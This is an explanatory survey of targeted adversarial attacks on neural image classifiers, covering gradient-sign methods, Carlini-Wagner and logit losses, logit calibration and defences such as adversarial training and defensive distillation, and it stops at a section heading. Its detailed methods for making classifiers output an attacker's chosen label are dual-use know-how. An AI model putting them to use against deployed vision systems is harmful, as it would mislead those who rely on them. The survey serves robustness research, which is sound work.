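# Targeted adversarial attacks on neural classifiers with feature and class-centre losses

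## What is a targeted attack, and what do gradient-sign methods do?

An adversarial attack on an image classifier is a small, deliberate change to a picture that makes the classifier mislabel it. The change is often too slight for a person to notice. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses the wrong label in advance and succeeds only if the classifier outputs that label. For example, if the attacker wants a dog labelled as an airplane, the label "cat" counts as failure. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label. Researchers use both kinds mainly to test how robust classifiers are, mostly on a few public collections of labelled pictures, including MNIST (handwritten digits in ten classes), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes).

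### What the attacker works on

The classifiers in this literature are neural networks. For the network a picture is a list of numbers, one for each pixel in each colour channel, so a colour picture 224 pixels wide and 224 high is a list of 150,528 values. The list passes through a stack of layers, and each layer turns its input into a new list of numbers. These intermediate numbers, the activations of a layer inside the network, are the features. The last layer turns features into logits, one score for each class, and a function named softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. In the notation of Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*:

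$$F(x)=\mathrm{softmax}(Z(x)),\qquad C(x)=\arg\max_i F(x)_i$$

Here $x$ is the image, $Z(x)$ the list of logits, $F(x)_i$ the probability of class $i$, and $C(x)$ the label, which is the class with the highest probability. Softmax preserves the order of the logits, so an attacker who wants class $t$ has to raise the logit of $t$ above all the others.

Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce a loss, usually the cross-entropy loss $J(x,y)=-\log p(y\mid x)$, where $p(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the network gives to class $y$ for the picture $x$. The loss is near zero when that probability is near one and grows without limit as the probability falls towards zero. An attacker can use the same loss but keep the weights fixed and adjust the picture.

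How much the picture may change depends on how one measures change. Carlini and Wagner list three common measures: the number of altered pixels ($L_0$), the Euclidean distance ($L_2$), and the largest change to any single pixel value ($L_\infty$). They add that none perfectly measures how similar two pictures look to a person. Gradient-sign methods usually use $L_\infty$, and the limit on it is the perturbation budget, $\epsilon$. Some papers write $\epsilon$ on the 0–255 scale of image files, and others on a scale from 0 to 1. A budget of 4 on the first scale equals 4/255, or about 0.016, on the second.

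The attacker's knowledge matters as much as the budget. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the weights and gradients of the victim model, the one the attack is meant to fool. In a transfer attack, the attacker makes the example on a source model and then tries it unchanged on the victim. Many papers, including *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a review of more than a hundred transfer attacks, call the source model a "surrogate".

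### The first attack already had a target

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues published the first attack on deep networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). Their targeted attack fixes a wrong label $t$ and searches for a picture $x'$, as close as possible to the original, that the network puts in class $t$.

$$\min_{x'}\ \|x-x'\|_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad C(x')=t,\quad x'\in[0,1]^m$$

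The last condition keeps all $m$ pixel values legal. The condition $C(x')=t$ is awkward, because a label jumps from one class to another and offers no slope to follow. Szegedy and colleagues therefore replaced it with a penalty:

$$\min_{x'}\ c\,\|x-x'\|_2^2+J(x',t)\quad\text{subject to}\quad x'\in[0,1]^m$$

The constant $c$ sets how heavily changes to the picture are penalised. Increasing it keeps the result closer to the original, but the attack may then miss the target. They solved the problem for several values of $c$ and kept the picture closest to the original that the network still classified as $t$. The attack is named after the solver they used, L-BFGS, a general-purpose minimiser that follows gradients. One of their figures shows a set of unrelated photographs, all classified as "ostrich" after being altered. They also noticed that an altered picture often fooled other networks,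 including ones with a different architecture or different training pictures, which was the first sign that transfer attacks were possible.

Saito and Roy (2018), in *Effects of Loss Functions And Target Representations on Adversarial Robustness*, count L-BFGS as the first targeted white-box attack on convolutional networks, the standard type of image network at the time. The better-known untargeted methods came later, largely for speed. L-BFGS was so slow that it was hard to train a network on its output at any scale. It also looks for the smallest change without setting a limit in advance, so the result may exceed a given budget.

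### One step along the sign of the gradient

A year later Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed the fast gradient sign method, which needs a single gradient:

$$x'=x+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x,y)\big)$$

Here $y$ is the true label. For each pixel value, the gradient $\nabla_x J(x,y)$ gives the rate at which the loss changes as that value increases. The sign function reduces each rate to plus or minus one. The attacker then moves every pixel value by the full budget $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss, and clips any value that leaves the legal range.

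Discarding the sizes looks wasteful, but for a linear function it is exactly right. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of the 150,528 pixel values, $s(x)=\sum_i w_i x_i$, and the absolute values of the weights average 0.001. Add $\epsilon$ wherever the weight is positive and subtract it wherever the weight is negative. Each pixel value then contributes $\epsilon|w_i|$ to the score and no two contributions cancel, so with a budget of 4/255 the score rises by

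$$\epsilon\sum_i|w_i|=\tfrac{4}{255}\times150{,}528\times0.001\approx2.36$$

The sign step changes no pixel value by more than 1.6% of its range. If the score is the difference between two logits, a rise of 2.36 in the score multiplies the odds of the one class against the other by about 10.6. Random noise of the same size has far less effect. If every weight has magnitude 0.001 and a coin toss decides whether each pixel value goes up or down, the average shift in the score is zero and the typical shift is about 0.006, nearly 400 times smaller than the shift from the sign step.

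Goodfellow and colleagues concluded from this arithmetic that many tiny changes to the input can add up to a large change in the output. The budget does not grow with the number of pixels, but the shift does, provided the average weight does not shrink as pictures get larger. They argued that deep networks are close enough to linear for the same thing to happen there. Their clearest example was a linear model, a logistic regression that separated handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% after a sign step of 0.25 on the 0–1 scale. That is a large budget, but MNIST pictures are almost pure black and white, and people still read them easily at that level.

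On a deep network, the gradient-sign step is only an approximation. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, report that it raises the error rate on ImageNet to about 63–69% for budgets from 2 to 32 on the 0–255 scale, so a budget sixteen times larger makes little difference. The gradient at the original image describes the loss only near that image, and a long step soon leaves that region.

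The same paper gives the targeted form:

$$x'=x-\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x,t)\big)$$

In the targeted version, the target $t$ replaces the true label, and a minus sign replaces the plus because the attacker now wants the loss for $t$ to fall. Both changes are necessary, since using the target label with the old plus sign would push the picture away from the class the attacker wants.

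### Many small steps

The obvious repair for a long step in a stale direction is to take short steps and recompute the gradient after each one. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, did this under the name "basic iterative method". In its targeted form, with $k$ counting the steps:

$$x_0=x,\qquad x_{k+1}=\mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big\{x_k-\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x_k,t)\big)\big\}$$

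The step size is $\alpha$. The clipping function keeps every pixel value within $\epsilon$ of its original value and inside the legal range. The untargeted form replaces $t$ with $y$ and the minus sign with a plus. Kurakin and colleagues changed each pixel value by 1 (out of 255) per step and used the smaller of $\epsilon+4$ and $1.25\epsilon$ as the number of steps, which gives 5 steps for $\epsilon=4$ and 20 for $\epsilon=16$.

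Projected gradient descent is nearly the same procedure. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the untargeted form as

$$x_{k+1}=\Pi_{x+\mathcal S}\big(x_k+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x_k,y))\big)$$

where $\mathcal S$ is the set of allowed changes, $\Pi$ moves the picture to the nearest point within that set, $L$ is the loss and $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. When $\mathcal S$ is an $L_\infty$ budget, that projection is the same clipping as before. What Mądry and colleagues added was random starting points inside the budget, and many of them. From as many as 100,000 starts around a single picture the attack ended at places far apart from each other, yet with very similar values of the loss and no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no other attack that relies on gradients alone would find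 much better maxima. Those runs all climbed the cross-entropy loss, so they are evidence about how well one can maximise that particular loss, and do not settle whether an attacker should be using it.

Momentum changes the direction of each step. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, keep a running total of past gradients and step along its sign. For a targeted attack:

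$$g_{k+1}=\mu\,g_k+\frac{\nabla_x J(x_k,t)}{\|\nabla_x J(x_k,t)\|_1},\qquad x_{k+1}=x_k-\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_{k+1})$$

The total $g$ starts at zero. The decay factor $\mu$ sets how much of the previous total is kept at each step, and $\mu=0$ gives the plain iterative method. Dividing each gradient by the sum of its absolute values puts all gradients on the same scale before they are added to the total. With $T$ steps of size $\alpha=\epsilon/T$, the change to the image cannot exceed the budget $\epsilon$.

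The running total is meant to help adversarial examples transfer to other networks. Dong and colleagues made untargeted examples on one ImageNet network, Inception v3, and tried them on another, Inception v4. A single sign step fooled Inception v3 on 72.3% of pictures and Inception v4 on 28.2%. With plain iteration the figures were 100% and 22.8%, and with momentum they were 100% and 48.8%. They think plain iteration fits the example too closely to the network it was made on, while the running total smooths the path and helps it escape poor local maxima. The momentum method won both the untargeted and the targeted attack competitions at the NIPS machine-learning conference in 2017.

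### Why a chosen class is harder to reach

Any image that a classifier puts in the attacker's chosen class is misclassified, but a misclassified image can land in any wrong class. A targeted attack can therefore never have more solutions than an untargeted one within the same perturbation budget. Carlini and Wagner treat an untargeted attack as running a targeted attack towards each wrong class and keeping the result closest to the original image. On ImageNet, that means choosing from 999 results instead of one. *Towards Robust Deep Learning with Ensemble Networks and Noisy Layers* (2020) treats both as targeted attacks whose sets of acceptable labels differ in size.

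An untargeted attack on an ImageNet classifier can succeed with any of the 999 wrong classes, and the easiest of these is often very close to the true one. Kurakin and colleagues complain in their physical-world paper that such attacks can yield "uninteresting misclassifications", such as one breed of sled dog for another. They therefore targeted the class that the network considered least likely for each picture, which tends to produce errors such as mistaking a dog for an airplane. The choice of target greatly affects how difficult an attack is, so results based on different choices are not directly comparable. Carlini and Wagner report results for a random target, the easiest target and the hardest target. The amount of computation researchers allow also hints that targeted attacks are harder than untargeted ones. In their 2026 benchmark, Wang and colleagues run untargeted attacks for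 10 steps and targeted attacks for 300.

In practice, a targeted attack can cause more errors than an untargeted one, because attacks do not always find the best solution. Saito and Roy ran targeted and untargeted projected gradient descent on the same ordinary MNIST network. At a budget of 0.04, the untargeted attack caused errors on 19.1% of pictures and the targeted attack reached a random target on 5.7%. At 0.08, the figures were 73.7% and 82.8%. Every picture that reaches its target class is also an error, so the untargeted search must have missed errors that were possible within the budget. Kurakin and colleagues report a similar result on ImageNet at a budget of 16 in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*. Their untargeted iterative attack reduced an undefended network's accuracy to 25.9%, while the iterative attack on the least likely class reduced it to 0.7%. Increasing the cross-entropy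 loss on the true label can therefore be a rather poor way to find an error, even when any error would do.

### Measuring success

The targeted success rate is the share of attacked pictures that the victim model puts in the chosen class:

$$\text{targeted success rate}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\big[C(x_i')=t_i\big]$$

where $N$ is the number of attacked pictures, $x_i'$ and $t_i$ are the $i$-th altered picture and its target, and the bracket counts 1 when the two labels agree and 0 otherwise.

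The baseline for a targeted success rate is chance. If an attack made the classifier's answers evenly random over 1,000 classes, it would hit the target about 0.1% of the time, but its untargeted success rate would be 99.9%. With ten classes, it would hit the target 10% of the time, so a 10% targeted rate is no better than chance on CIFAR-10 but far above chance on ImageNet. The baseline for an untargeted rate is the model's existing error rate. Carlini and Wagner note that if a classifier is right only 80% of the time, an untargeted attack needs no change for the other 20% of inputs. "Attack success rate" can mean either quantity, and Wang and colleagues' formula counts any answer other than the true label as a success.

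Robust accuracy measures the defender's success as the share of pictures that the model still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried within the budget. The figure can be much too high, because a better attack can lower it and no attack can raise it. For example, defensive distillation had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner's attacks then succeeded against it on every picture.

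If no change within the budget can push an image out of its true class, no targeted attack within that budget can succeed on it either. The targeted success rate therefore cannot exceed 100% minus the true robust accuracy. But published robust accuracies are upper estimates, so a targeted attack with a better loss can exceed the limit they imply, which shows that the published figure was too high.

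### The kinds of defence

Adversarial training, the most studied defence, trains a model on adversarial examples made against it as it learns. Goodfellow and colleagues did this with their one-step method, which reduced an MNIST network's error rate on fast-gradient-sign examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. But an ImageNet network that Kurakin and colleagues trained on one-step examples kept 73.9% accuracy against one-step attacks at a budget of 16 and only 1.5% against the iterative attack that targets the least likely class.

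Mądry and colleagues restated the idea as a game between two optimisers, a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal S}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

The inner part is the attack. Given a picture $x$ with true label $y$, it finds the allowed change $\delta$ that maximizes the loss. The outer part is training, which chooses the weights $\theta$ that minimize the average of this worst-case loss over the data $\mathcal D$. In practice, projected gradient descent carries out the inner part, which adds many gradient computations to every training step.

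The inner attack is untargeted and uses the ordinary classification loss, but if that loss stays small for every change in $\mathcal S$, no attack within the budget can succeed, whatever its target or loss function. This guarantee requires solving the inner problem exactly, and projected gradient descent solves it only approximately. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network this way that kept 46% accuracy against the strongest white-box attacks they tried, far more than an undefended network keeps.

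Other defences leave the classifier's training unchanged or add steps around the classifier. Purification cleans a picture with a denoiser or a generative model before classification. Randomised smoothing adds random noise to many copies of a picture, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. Detection looks for signs of tampering so that the system can reject the input. An adaptive attack is designed with full knowledge of the defence, and a defence that has faced only standard gradient-sign attacks has not yet been tested rigorously.

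## Which loss should a targeted attack minimise at the output?

An attacker chooses a loss to minimise and a step rule that turns the gradient of that loss into a change to the picture. The gradient-sign methods described so far pair the cross-entropy loss with sign steps, but each can be changed separately. *Towards Transferable Targeted Attack* (Li, Deng and colleagues) and *On Success and Simplicity* (Zhao, Liu and Larson, 2020) replace the cross-entropy loss and keep the sign steps. Carlini and Wagner change both, using a loss computed from the logits and taking steps with Adam, a general-purpose optimiser that sets the step for each pixel value from running averages of the gradient and its square.

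| Attack | Proposed by | Loss | Step rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-BFGS | Szegedy and colleagues | Cross-entropy for the target, plus a distance penalty | L-BFGS solver |
| Basic iterative method | Kurakin and colleagues | Cross-entropy for the target | Sign of the gradient |
| Momentum method | Dong and colleagues | Cross-entropy for the target | Sign of a running total |
| Carlini-Wagner | Carlini and Wagner | Logit margin, plus a distance penalty | Adam |
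| Po+Trip | Li and colleagues | Poincaré distance plus a triplet term | Sign of a running total |
| Logit attack | Zhao and colleagues | Minus the target logit | Sign of a running total |

An attack can therefore be both a gradient-sign attack and a feature attack. In their 2026 benchmark, Wang and colleagues put attacks with a new loss, most of them aimed at features, in a separate category, and by default they run those attacks with sign steps and momentum. When a new attack beats an old one, it is worth checking whether the loss or the update rule changed.

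### The cross-entropy gradient

Write $z_j$ for the logit of class $j$ and $p_j$ for its probability. For a target $t$, the cross-entropy loss is

$$L=-\log p_t=-z_t+\log\sum_j e^{z_j}$$

Differentiating the logarithm of the sum gives the gradient of every logit, weighted by the probability of its class. Because the probabilities add up to one, the terms regroup into comparisons between the target and each rival:

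$$\nabla_x L=-\nabla_x z_t+\sum_j p_j\nabla_x z_j=\sum_{j\neq t}p_j\,\big(\nabla_x z_j-\nabla_x z_t\big)$$

A step down this gradient raises the target logit and lowers each rival logit in proportion to its class's probability. *Logit Margin Matters* (Weng, Luo and colleagues, 2023) derives the same sum for the last layer's features, where each comparison becomes $W_j-W_t$, the difference between the weight vectors that turn features into the two logits.

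Suppose there are three classes, with logits of 10 for the target and 5 and 0 for its rivals. The probabilities are about 0.9933, 0.0067 and 0.00005. The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the target logit is $p_t-1$, or about −0.007. The loss $-z_t$, which depends only on the target logit, has a derivative of −1 everywhere, which is almost 150 times larger in magnitude.

Li et al. and Zhao et al. both give the usual "vanishing gradient" explanation for why targeted examples made with cross-entropy transfer poorly. As the target's probability approaches one, the gradient shrinks towards zero, so they argue that further steps achieve little.

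### What survives a sign step

The explanation is incomplete because a sign step ignores the size of the gradient. A pixel value with a gradient of 0.007 moves as far as one with a gradient of 1. The normalised momentum used by Dong and colleagues also removes the gradient's overall size.

To see what is left, separate the size from the direction:

$$-\nabla_x L=(1-p_t)\Big(\nabla_x z_t-\sum_{j\neq t}q_j\nabla_x z_j\Big),\qquad q_j=\frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_{k\neq t}e^{z_k}}$$

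The weights $q_j$ do not depend on the target logit, so the target's confidence affects the gradient only through the factor $1-p_t$, which the sign function removes.

The rivals' weights depend heavily on which rival is closest. In the example, the rival with a logit of 5 gets 99.3% of the weight. A late cross-entropy step on ImageNet can therefore amount to raising the target's logit and lowering those of one or two rivals out of 999. The loss $-z_t$ acts only on the target's logit. Taking the sign of the gradient does not remove this difference in direction. The difference could well affect transfer, because the closest rival on the source model may not be the closest on the victim.

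The size of the gradients matters again when the attacker adds them up raw. The algorithm that Li and colleagues print keeps a running total of raw gradients and then takes its sign. With a decay factor of 1, ten early gradients of size 1 that point the same way outweigh a later gradient of size 0.007 by about 1,400 to one. Normalising each gradient first reduces the ratio to ten to one. Successive changes to the picture become nearly identical and the attack stops adapting, which Li and colleagues call "noise curing". They saw it in the normalised version too, although they averaged over only ten pictures.

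Rounding can also stop an attack. In the usual 32-bit format, a probability within about $3\times10^{-8}$ of one rounds to one. With a single rival, this happens when the target's logit leads by about 17, and code that computes the target logit's gradient as $p_t-1$ then returns exactly zero. Once the lead passes roughly 100, the rival's probability also rounds to zero. Every logit's gradient is then zero, so an attack that steps by the sign of the gradient no longer changes the picture. Ordinary networks may never reach such leads. In one experiment by Weng and colleagues, the lead levelled off at around 10, where a single rival still has a probability of about $4.5\times10^{-5}$. But this kind of rounding accounted for much of the apparent success of one well-known defence.

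### The Carlini-Wagner margin loss

Carlini and Wagner's loss compares the target with its strongest rival only:

$$f(x')=\max\Big(\max_{i\neq t}Z(x')_i-Z(x')_t,\ -\kappa\Big)$$

The inner difference is positive while another class scores higher than the target and negative once the target scores highest. The constant $\kappa$ sets how far ahead the target must be before the loss stops decreasing. Carlini and Wagner set it to zero in their main attacks because they wanted the smallest change that works. A larger $\kappa$ gives examples that the network classifies with more confidence.

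The full attack for Euclidean distance is

$$\min_w\ \big\|\tfrac12(\tanh w+1)-x\big\|_2^2+c\,f\big(\tfrac12(\tanh w+1)\big)$$

The tanh function keeps every pixel value between 0 and 1 for any $w$. A 20-round binary search chooses $c$, with up to 10,000 Adam steps in each round. Plain gradient descent and gradient descent with momentum found examples of the same quality as Adam did, but more slowly.

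Carlini and Wagner compared seven losses on MNIST. With random targets, cross-entropy and the margin loss both succeeded every time, but the average distance from the original image was 4.35 with cross-entropy and 3.47 with the margin loss. Three losses that used the softmax probabilities directly succeeded in only 44–55% of attempts on the same task.

They attribute this to the balance between the two terms. If a loss is nearly flat at the original picture and steep close to the goal, $c$ has to be huge to get the search moving, and is then far too large later. This explanation fits a loss on the probability itself, which barely changes while the target is improbable. It fits cross-entropy less well, because the derivative of cross-entropy with respect to the target logit starts close to −1, as derived above.

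On an undefended ImageNet network, with the least likely class as the target, Carlini and Wagner's $L_\infty$ attack always succeeded, and the largest change to any pixel value averaged 0.01 on a 0–1 scale. The iterative sign method with cross-entropy succeeded on 98% of images, with an average largest change of 0.03. The one-step method never succeeded. Carlini and Wagner's attack differs from the iterative method in both loss and step rule, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. The results suggest that cross-entropy with enough small steps works reasonably well for targeted attacks on an undefended network.

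### Defensive distillation

The margin loss became well known through attacks on defensive distillation. In this defence, the defender first trains a network with a softened softmax, which divides all logits by a temperature $T$ before turning them into probabilities. The defender then trains a second network of the same size at the same temperature, using the first network's probabilities on the training images as labels. When using the second network, the defender sets $T$ back to 1.

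Training at a high temperature makes the second network produce logits about $T$ times larger than usual. With $T=100$, Carlini and Wagner found that the absolute values of a picture's ten logits added up to 482 on average, against 5.8 without distillation. With logits this large, the softmax gives one class a probability of one and usually gives the others exactly zero. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss also rounds to zero, so L-BFGS stops without making progress. In the defence's original MNIST tests, attack success fell from 91% at $T=1$ to 24% at $T=5$ and 0.5% at $T=100$.

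Two short reports from July 2016 came to opposite conclusions about defensive distillation. Papernot and McDaniel (2016), in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, reported that it also worked against the fast gradient sign method. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, shrank the inputs to the softmax and made two other small changes to a standard attack. The modified attack reached the chosen class on 96.4% of pictures while altering 4.7% of the pixels on average.

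Carlini and Wagner's longer paper explains that dividing the logits by $T$ restores the gradient, so L-BFGS works again. The margin loss doesn't need this correction because it bypasses the softmax. With this loss, their attack never failed on distilled networks, although the average Euclidean change for random targets rose from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10.

Rounding does not explain every failure, because the fast gradient sign method still failed after the same division by $T$. Carlini and Wagner write that they cannot explain this. The method was already weak against their undefended MNIST network, where it reached a random target on only 42% of pictures.

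Another attack, which picks pixels one pair at a time by their effect on the logits, failed on distilled networks even though it avoids the softmax. It weighs a change in a class the network is very unlikely to predict as heavily as a change in the target's strongest rival, and large logits magnify those irrelevant changes. Using logits is therefore not enough on its own, and how the attack weighs the rival classes also matters.

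### Poincaré distance with a triplet term

Carlini and Wagner mostly wanted the smallest change that fools a known network. Later work on output losses aimed at attacks that transfer to other networks. In that setting, the attacker usually uses the whole perturbation budget and wants the target class to score as far above the others as possible.

Li and colleagues had two complaints about cross-entropy. One was the shrinking gradient, and the other was that an example can approach the target class without moving far from the true one. Their answer to the shrinking gradient measures distance in a Poincaré ball, a model of curved space in which distances grow without limit towards the edge:

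$$L_{Po}=\operatorname{arccosh}\Big(1+\frac{2\|u-v\|^2}{(1-\|u\|^2)(1-\|v\|^2)}\Big),\quad u=\frac{l(x')}{\|l(x')\|_1},\quad v=\max(e_t-\xi,0)$$

Here $l(x')$ is the list of logits, averaged over the source models if there are several, and $e_t$ is a list with a 1 for the target and 0 for every other class. Because $e_t$ lies on the edge, infinitely far from every other point, Li and colleagues subtract $\xi=0.0001$ to move it just inside. The gradient grows as the logits approach the target.

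A triplet term deals with the true class $y$:

$$L_{Trip}=\big[D(l(x'),e_t)-D(l(x'),e_y)+\gamma\big]_+,\qquad D(l,e)=1-\frac{|l\cdot e|}{\|l\|_2\,\|e\|_2}$$

The bracket counts as zero when its contents are negative. The term falls as the logits turn towards the target and away from the true class. Oddly, the absolute value makes a strongly negative logit count as just as close to its class as a strongly positive one. The total loss is $L_{Po}+\lambda L_{Trip}$, with $\lambda=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.007$.

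Li and colleagues compared the Poincaré distance and a triplet term with cross-entropy on 1,000 images and six ordinary ImageNet networks. They held out one network as the victim and made the adversarial examples on an ensemble of the other five, with a perturbation budget of 16 and 20 steps. With the image randomly resized and padded at each step, cross-entropy had an average targeted success rate of 29.1% on the held-out network. The Poincaré distance raised this to 35.9%, and the triplet term raised it to 38.0%.

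The advantage depended on stopping early. When Zhao and colleagues repeated the comparison in a similar set-up, Po+Trip was ahead of cross-entropy after 20 steps, 56.8% to 51.6%, but behind after 100, 84.4% to 87.7%. They suspect that the growing gradients make the steps too large, so the attack overshoots. This explanation has the same weakness as the vanishing-gradient one, because a sign step has a fixed length however large the gradient becomes. Growing gradients can, however, give recent steps more weight in an unnormalised running total.

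### Raising the target logit

The loss that Zhao and colleagues propose is about as simple as a targeted loss can be:

$$L_{Logit}=-z_t$$

They compared it with cross-entropy and Po+Trip on 1,000 ImageNet pictures at a budget of 16. All three attacks moved each pixel value by 2 out of 255 per step, and all three used momentum, smoothed gradients and random resizing. These are the targeted success rates for examples made on ResNet-50, first after 20 steps and then after 300:

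| Loss | On DenseNet-121 | On VGG-16 | On Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 26.9% → 42.6% | 17.3% → 30.4% | 2.4% → 4.1% |
| Po+Trip | 26.7% → 54.7% | 18.8% → 34.4% | 2.9% → 5.9% |
| Target logit | 29.3% → 72.5% | 24.0% → 62.7% | 3.0% → 9.4% |

At 20 steps, the usual number at the time, the three losses are hard to tell apart on two of the victims. By 300 steps, the logit loss leads by a wide margin on DenseNet-121 and VGG-16. Earlier researchers had good reason to think targeted examples barely transfer, because they stopped their attacks too early to see this improvement. The logit loss has a smaller advantage when the source model is poor. With Inception v3 as the source and ResNet-50 as the victim, it reached only 2.9% after 300 steps, against 2.4% for cross-entropy.

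The choice of target can reverse the ranking of the losses. When the target was the class the network ranked second, cross-entropy did best, with 89.9% against 83.8% for the logit loss. When the target was the class ranked last, cross-entropy fell to 25.1% and the logit loss to 52.8%. This would make sense if direction matters most. For a runner-up, the true class is the main obstacle, and cross-entropy concentrates on lowering its score.

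Zhao and colleagues also found that attacks using the Carlini-Wagner loss transfer consistently worse than those using the plain logit loss, which again suggests that the gradient's direction matters. Until the Carlini-Wagner loss goes flat, its derivative with respect to the target logit stays at −1, so its gradient does not vanish. However, like cross-entropy late in the attack, it focuses on the nearest rival class. The comparison is evidence about direction only if $\kappa$ is large enough to keep the loss active, because at $\kappa=0$ the gradient becomes zero as soon as the target logit is the largest.

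The logit loss also helps when the attack isn't transferred to another model. Zhao and colleagues made a single perturbation for each ImageNet class and added it to all 1,000 pictures. On VGG-16, averaged over all the classes, 65.9% of the pictures were classified as the chosen class with the logit loss, and 20.1% with cross-entropy. The logit loss soon became a default. *AutoAugment Input Transformation for Highly Transferable Targeted Attacks* (Lu, Liu and He, 2023) used it with 300 steps for every attack it compared.

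### Calibrating the logit margin

A high target logit is only useful if the logits of competing classes don't rise with it. Weng and colleagues tracked the logits of 50 adversarial examples while generating them on ResNet-50. With cross-entropy, the target logit and its closest competitors all rose quickly at first. Then the margin between them levelled off, and all the logits began to fall together. Po+Trip behaved the same way with a slight delay, despite its growing gradients. This is unsurprising because it divides the logits by their total size, so the loss doesn't improve when they all grow in proportion. With the logit loss, the margin kept growing, but the competing logits also rose considerably.

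Weng and colleagues therefore went back to cross-entropy and rescaled the logits before the softmax. The simplest version divides them by a constant temperature, as distillation does:

$$\tilde z_i=\frac{z_i}{T}$$

If the margin levels off at $v$ under ordinary cross-entropy, it should level off at $vT$ under the rescaled loss. In the paper's plots, the target logit and the margin kept rising with $T=5$ and $T=20$, and the curves for $T=20$ looked much like those for the plain logit loss.

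Temperature changes the gradient's direction as well as its size. With two rival logits at 5 and 0, the higher one gets 99.3% of the weight at $T=1$, 73% at $T=5$ and 56% at $T=20$. At very high temperatures, all rivals count equally. If a network's logits always add up to the same number, lowering the average rival is then the same as raising the target, so the gradients of the rescaled loss and the logit loss point in the same direction. This would explain the resemblance at $T=20$. The temperature experiment cannot separate the two explanations, because a higher temperature both slows the shrinking of the gradient and spreads the weight over more rivals.

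A second version avoids having to choose a temperature and divides by the current gap between the two highest logits:

$$\tilde z_i=\frac{z_i}{\hat z_1-\hat z_2}$$

After the division, the top two logits are always exactly 1 apart. The probability of the target therefore stays below $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 73%, and the loss never runs out of gradient. The third version drops cross-entropy and minimises the angle between the picture's last-layer features $\phi$ and the target's weight vector:

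$$L_{cos}=-\frac{W_t^\top\phi(x')}{\|W_t\|\,\|\phi(x')\|}$$

This is already close to a class-centre loss, with $W_t$ as the fixed vector that stands for the class.

Weng and colleagues report that calibration beats the earlier losses in transfer attacks on ImageNet, but the best version depends on the source model. In a follow-up, *Improving Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attack via Normalized Logit Calibration*, Weng, Luo and Li (2024) note that a temperature of 5 suited ResNet-50 and 10 suited DenseNet-121, while VGG-16 did better with the margin version. An attacker with a new source model would have to tune the loss again.

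They first tried dividing the logits by their standard deviation $\sigma$ times $T$. This beat the plain logit loss but did worse than the temperature and margin versions, because $\sigma$ grows with the target logit and flattens the probabilities too much. Their final version divides every logit by

$$C=\frac{\hat z_1-\mu}{\sigma T}$$

where $\mu$ is the mean logit. The highest logit then always stands $\sigma T$ above the mean, and Weng and colleagues report better transfer than with any of the earlier calibrations.

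### Several losses in one attack

When an attacker adds two losses together, their relative gradient sizes matter even with sign steps, because the step follows the sign of the summed gradient. If one term has a much larger gradient than the other, it sets the direction of the step at most pixels. A cross-entropy term's gradient can shrink until it has little effect on the sum as the classifier becomes confident in the target class, while a logit term's gradient does not shrink in this way.

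*Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks* (2022) adds a second term to the loss that makes the features of the whole image similar to those of a random crop. The extra term helped in every combination tested, but only modestly alongside the logit loss. According to the paper, this is because the logit loss can improve without limit while the cosine similarity in the feature term cannot exceed one, so the logit term outweighs the feature term.

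Recent work has looked for better ways to combine losses than a fixed sum. MOS-Attack, published in 2025, treats several losses as separate objectives and optimises them at once. In 2026, Al-Najjar and Jelasity, in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, used two losses one after the other. Their starting point was APGD, a version of projected gradient descent that adjusts its own step size. It can use cross-entropy or the difference-of-logits ratio (DLR), which in its targeted form is

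$$L_{DLR\text{-}t}=-\frac{z_y-z_t}{z_{\pi_1}-\frac12(z_{\pi_3}+z_{\pi_4})}$$

The attack maximises this quantity, where $z_{\pi_k}$ is the $k$-th highest logit. Multiplying every logit by 100 leaves the quantity unchanged because the factor cancels. The oversized logits that defensive distillation produces therefore do not weaken the attack.

Al-Najjar and Jelasity's new attack is untargeted. It opens with cross-entropy and switches to the untargeted form of DLR for the main search. They compared it with a targeted attack that tries several wrong classes in turn and counts any error as a success. The table gives the robust accuracy of three adversarially trained networks at a budget of 8/255, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack:

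| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 70.28% | 44.06% | 37.43% |
| DLR only | 68.23% | 39.59% | 32.52% |
| Cross-entropy, then DLR | 67.67% | 39.00% | 31.44% |
| DLR, then cross-entropy | 69.55% | 43.01% | 36.45% |
| Targeted DLR | 67.29% | 38.81% | 31.28% |

The order of the losses matters, and cross-entropy works better at the start of an attack than as the main loss. The combined attack comes within 0.4 percentage points of the targeted one and takes between a seventh and a fifth of the time. On Tiny ImageNet, relying on cross-entropy alone would have overstated the network's robust accuracy by about six percentage points.

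## How does an attack imitate the internal features of another class?

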